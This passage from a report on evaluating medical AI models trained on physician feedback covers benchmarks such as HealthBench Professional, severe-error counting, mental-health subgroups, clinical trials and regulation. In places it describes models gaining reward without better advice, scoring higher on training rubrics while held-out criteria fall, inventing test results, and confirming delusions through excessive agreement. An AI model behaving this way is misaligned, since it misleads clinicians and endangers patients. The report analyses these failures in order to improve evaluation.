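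Random samples reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. A sample of 300 pairs has a 95% chance of containing at least one corrupt pair if 1% of all pairs are corrupt, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are. Examining the trained model's internal activity may catch some of what the samples miss. In the OpenAI experiments, the pattern linked to toxic characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the health answers were wrong, although the team still found no misalignment when it questioned the model.

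## Deciding whether the trained model is safe to use

A rising reward isn't enough reason to release a model, because the model can earn a higher reward without giving better advice. Developers need other evidence, and it makes sense to start with the evidence that is easiest to collect, so that they can reject a bad model before it reaches a patient.

| Evidence, in order | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
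|---|---|---|
| Scores on physicians' criteria kept out of training | A model that learned the training rubrics and little else | Faults that no criterion describes |
| Blinded comparison with the untrained model, by clinicians who supplied no labels | Padding, or training that made answers worse overall | Rare dangers, and mistakes that most clinicians share |
| Counts of severe errors and omissions | A good average that hides a few dangerous answers | Errors that the reviewers don't notice |
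| Results by specialty and patient group | A weakness that the average dilutes | Weaknesses in groups with very few cases |
| Supervised trial in practice | Good answers that people misread or ignore, or questions that leave out a key fact | Very rare or slow harm |

### Criteria kept out of training

A developer should hold back whole sets of criteria from training, because holding back some questions isn't enough if they are graded on criteria similar to those used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on case-specific criteria rose while the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the team had held back, fell by half. The held-back criteria should preferably come from physicians who wrote none of the training rubrics, and the developer should set the pass mark before seeing any results.

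OpenAI published a new test of this general kind in April 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) contains 525 conversations about patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and settled the rubric for each conversation. The team selected the conversations from 15,079 candidates, making those that were difficult for recent OpenAI models about 3.5 times as common as they were among the candidates. In about a third of the conversations, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail.

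GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, and physicians' answers scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own and 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best model from another company.

The doctors had a fair chance. They were specialists in the relevant field, with web access and no time limit. Selecting questions that OpenAI's models found hard should also have lowered those models' scores more than the doctors'. The scoring discourages padding by taking off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 5,000-character answer loses nearly 9 points.

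But specialists with unlimited time earned fewer than half the points, which is odd. Either they wrote poor answers, or the rubrics give points for a lot that a competent doctor wouldn't bother to write down. A doctor advising a colleague about the father's fall might write "scan him today, and reverse the warfarin if there's a bleed", which is good advice but would miss most items on a long list. The model's lead of 15.3 points shows that it covered more of the rubric items, but is much weaker evidence that its answers were safer.

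OpenAI also built the test, chose the questions and used GPT-5.4 to mark the answers, including GPT-5.4's own, which risks bias toward its own answers. The results don't show what training on physicians' feedback contributed. The clinical product beat plain GPT-5.4 by 10.9 points, but both run on the same model, so the gap could come from the product's search tool or its instructions. The Decoder notes that the cause is unclear.

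### An outside rerun

*InclusionMed* (November 2026) reran HealthBench Professional on 22 models, using eight answers per question and the same length adjustment. It did not test GPT-5.4 or ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the 59.0 is still OpenAI's own measurement. The project is independent of OpenAI, but many of its collaborators work at Ant Group, which also develops medical models and employs most of the *ClinAlign* team.

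The rerun shows how much a ranking depends on the test. Its breakdown covers the ten models with the best overall scores. OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, took the top two places in all six named specialties on HealthBench Professional. On PhysicianBench, which has models carry out 100 tasks in a simulated records system, they came seventh and ninth of the ten. Astra completed 46% of the tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.1.

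OpenAI's models may be better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks. They may also have learned OpenAI's idea of a good answer, which would score well on OpenAI's own test. The rerun can't separate these explanations, but a hospital that wants a model to enter orders would choose badly if it relied only on HealthBench Professional.

### Comparing with the model before training

Clinicians should next compare the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. Comparing them with answers from doctors or a rival's model wouldn't isolate the effect of the training, because doctors and rival models differ from the trained model in other ways too. OpenAI can't use GPT-5.4 as the baseline because, according to Singhal, the company emphasized health throughout the GPT-5 family's training. It would need a version trained without the physicians' feedback.

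As with tests of the reward model, the clinicians who judge the trained model should not be the ones who supplied the labels. New clinicians may share the labellers' preferences, but if they don't, the test can reveal the difference.

Deciding whether the trained model is safe to use requires more comparisons than many studies collect. If clinicians' true rate of preferring the trained model is 60%, a developer needs about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If the true rate is 55%, the developer needs about 780. Several comparisons by the same doctor provide less information than the same number from different doctors.

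### What 28 conversations could contain

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, the company's physician advisers tried the tool in 6,924 conversations during their daily work. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*.

The remaining 0.4% is about 28 conversations (25 to 31, allowing for rounding), assuming one rating for each. The 99.6% figure doesn't measure how dangerous those answers were. It would be the same whether they all cited a slightly outdated paper, which would be no reason to delay the product, or told families to watch a bleeding patient at home, which would be a very good reason to delay it.

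Even if none of the 28 was dangerous, the test couldn't rule out rare dangerous answers. When a test of $n$ cases finds no severe errors, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Here that is 3 in 6,924, or about 1 in 2,300. At a million conversations a week, a rate just under that limit would still produce more than 400 dangerous answers. OpenAI claims, according to The Decoder, that millions of clinicians already use ChatGPT weekly, so a million conversations a week is plausible.

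Like MedArena's users, the advisers were presumably asking their own questions, so they may also have missed some errors. If they noticed only half of the faulty answers, the real number would be about 56. Omissions like the one in Answer A are even harder to notice.

*CLR-voyance* shows that an automatic safety count can look reassuring even when doctors find dangerous errors in a model's answers. On the team's own test, CLR-voyance-8B triggered the rubric's deductions for unsafe behaviour 1.30% of the time, compared with 1.79% for GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues also sorted the comments their four doctors wrote about the model's answers. Thirty-seven comments concerned invented content, and 27 concerned diagnoses of heart attack that the patient's record didn't support. Some of the answers with these diagnoses recommended clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding. In one case the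 model made up blood test results that reversed the diagnosis.

All of these comments came from the obesity cases, and one of the two family doctors wrote nearly all of the comments on those cases, so the count depended heavily on who chose to comment. A developer should ask every reviewer, for every answer, what is the worst that would probably happen if the patient followed it. Reviewers can answer on a short scale from no harm to death. To catch omissions, they should write down what the answer must contain before reading it.

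OpenAI came closer to this in June. The panel that compared its models' answers with physicians' also recorded faults, such as missed warning signs and failures to ask for context, across 3,500 responses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant had fewer faults than the physicians. Reporting faults is more useful than reporting an average score, and would be more useful still if it included how severe each fault was.

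### Three conversations about psychosis

A strong average can also hide a weakness that affects only some patients. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in BMJ Mental Health, found that only 332 of the 5,000 conversations in the original HealthBench concern mental health.

| Subject | Share of the 332 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
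| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

A model could score zero on all three psychosis conversations and lose at most 0.06 points out of 100 on the whole test. Handling all three well would also be weak evidence that a model is safe, because one that fails more than half of such conversations will sometimes get three right in a row. A model that agrees too readily can do serious damage in these conversations by confirming a delusion.

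The analysis found that scores for mental health as a whole ranged from 3.4 points below overall scores to 4.7 points above them on a 100-point scale. A developer who reported mental health as one category would therefore see nothing alarming but would still know almost nothing about how the model performs on psychosis.

Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, counted 610 mental-health conversations in the same test, using a broad definition that included sleep, attention disorders and memory problems. Only 19 were about suicide or self-harm, while 112 were about mental health around pregnancy and birth. That ratio of nearly six to one is about the same as the ratio of postpartum depression to suicidal crisis in the other count, so the imbalance doesn't depend on how broadly mental health is defined.

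In a test of 20 models, newer versions didn't always score higher. Kimi K3 scored 56.8, while its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, scored 62.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4, though that gap could be due to chance. A new version therefore needs its own results for each group.

The *InclusionMed* figures show a similar problem, since two models that score almost equally on medical understanding can differ widely on safety. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on questions of medical understanding, about a point below Claude Fable 5.1, but its score of 21.0 on safety and ethics was more than 27 points below Claude's.

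Several groups published tests in August and September 2026 that cover some of the missing ground:

- Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis, but some still struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide.
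- A study in Nature Medicine ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, and psychosis was one of the five vulnerabilities it gave its users. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thinking as a conversation went on.
- OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test built with more than 80 licensed experts, meant to cover everyday difficulties as well as emergencies.

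Simulated users let a developer test the model in hundreds of conversations about a rare condition, which no sample of ordinary questions would contain. But a language model playing someone with psychosis may not talk like a person who has it.

### Trying the model in practice

All the tests so far give the model a complete question and judge the text it writes. Real users can leave out important facts or fail to act on the answer. The daughter might never mention warfarin, because she doesn't know it matters. Or she might get Answer B, show it to her father, and give in when he refuses to go.

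*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (AIhub, 2026) cites work by Bean and colleagues on patients who use language models as medical assistants, in which performance differed by 61 percentage points between evaluation and real use. The article attributes the gap to the tests' unstated assumptions about the task and the outcome, not to bad test design. In the father's case, the assumption about the task is that the question contains the facts that matter, and the assumption about the outcome is that a good answer leads to good care.

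The best evidence from real care is still the Penda Health study in Nairobi, which only compared care with an AI copilot to care without one. A trial needs a third group, whose clinicians use the model as it was before training on clinicians' judgements, to show whether that training helped.

A cautious trial would begin with the model drafting advice that nobody acts on, which reviewers would compare with what the doctors did. In the next stage, clinicians would see the advice but have to approve it before it reaches a patient. The developer should assign whole clinics to each version, because a doctor who switches between versions will remember what they learned from the earlier one. The results should include return visits, serious harm, unnecessary referrals and how often clinicians overruled the model.

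CLR-voyance-8B is in daily use, but Nagar and colleagues report very little about that use. After a five-month pilot with an earlier model and a positive trial of the new one, the partner hospital deployed the new model across its network. Clinicians choose which parts of a note the model should draft, then accept or edit the text before saving it. The model has only 8 billion parameters because the hospital's own computers can't run a larger one at an acceptable speed.

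Nagar and colleagues report that the model had been running for more than six months, had processed over 1.03 trillion tokens and was drafting thousands of notes a day. These figures show that the system is reliable enough for heavy use and that clinicians haven't abandoned it. The team doesn't report patient outcomes, how often clinicians changed the drafts, or how many errors reached patients' records. The hospital could probably measure how often clinicians change the drafts easily, by comparing each draft with the saved note.

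### When the labellers start to rely on the model

Developers can see what happens at full scale only after they release the model. OpenAI automatically monitors ChatGPT's health conversations, which amount to billions of messages a week. In June it reported that the share of responses with at least one suspected factual error had fallen by 71% in two months.

That reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A fall from 1% to 0.29% would still leave 2.9 million flagged responses in every billion. A monitor for factual errors would also miss Answer A, which is dangerous because of what it leaves out. Clinicians therefore need to read a random sample of conversations as well as the flagged ones.

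Retraining brings a subtler problem. Suppose 80% of doctors prefer an answer that asks whether the patient takes a blood thinner, but the released model rarely asks. After a year of reading its answers, many doctors stop expecting the question, and only 40% prefer the answer that includes it. The effect on a majority vote of three doctors is large:

| Doctors who prefer the answer with the question | Majority votes that favour it |
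|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% |

New labels would correct the model at 80%, but at 40% they train it to ask even less often. The usual checks wouldn't reveal this because the doctors and the model have changed in the same way, so agreement between the reward and the clinicians would look as high as before. The numbers are invented, but this can happen even if doctors rely on the model only modestly.

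Notes that clinicians accept without changes carry the same risk. If a hospital trains its next model on its saved notes, the model learns partly from its predecessor's writing. Nagar and colleagues don't say they do this with CLR-voyance-8B, although they trained the earlier model on the hospital's notes.

OpenAI says it doesn't train on conversations in ChatGPT for Clinicians, so those conversations shouldn't directly influence the model. Clinicians' use of the product could still influence it indirectly, because OpenAI's physician advisers use the product at work and also review its answers.

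A developer can limit the problem by keeping a set of cases that clinicians judged before the release, and testing every new version on it. When guidelines change, someone has to update the set to match the new guidelines, rather than what doctors now prefer. It also helps to recruit some labellers who don't use the model, and to have clinicians write their own advice on a small random share of cases before they see the model's answer. Each label should include a note of whether the clinician had already seen that answer.

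### What regulators require after retraining

American and European device rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Whether software counts depends largely on what its developer says it is for, so the rules may not cover a general chatbot or a tool that drafts notes.

In the United States, the developer of a regulated device generally has to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily be such a change. The main exception is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the developer will make and test them. Updates that stay within the plan then don't need a new submission.

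In the European Union, an independent certifier called a notified body generally has to assess significant changes to all but the lowest-risk medical devices. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the FDA's. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the developer specified in advance and the first assessment covered don't count as substantial modifications. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to medical devices.

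Under both systems, a developer benefits from deciding early how to judge a retrained model. A plan to "retrain on new feedback from clinicians" is too vague because it doesn't limit how the model may change. A usable plan would specify who supplies the labels, which fixed cases the new model must pass, how many severe errors are acceptable in each patient group, and when the developer will go back to the previous model.
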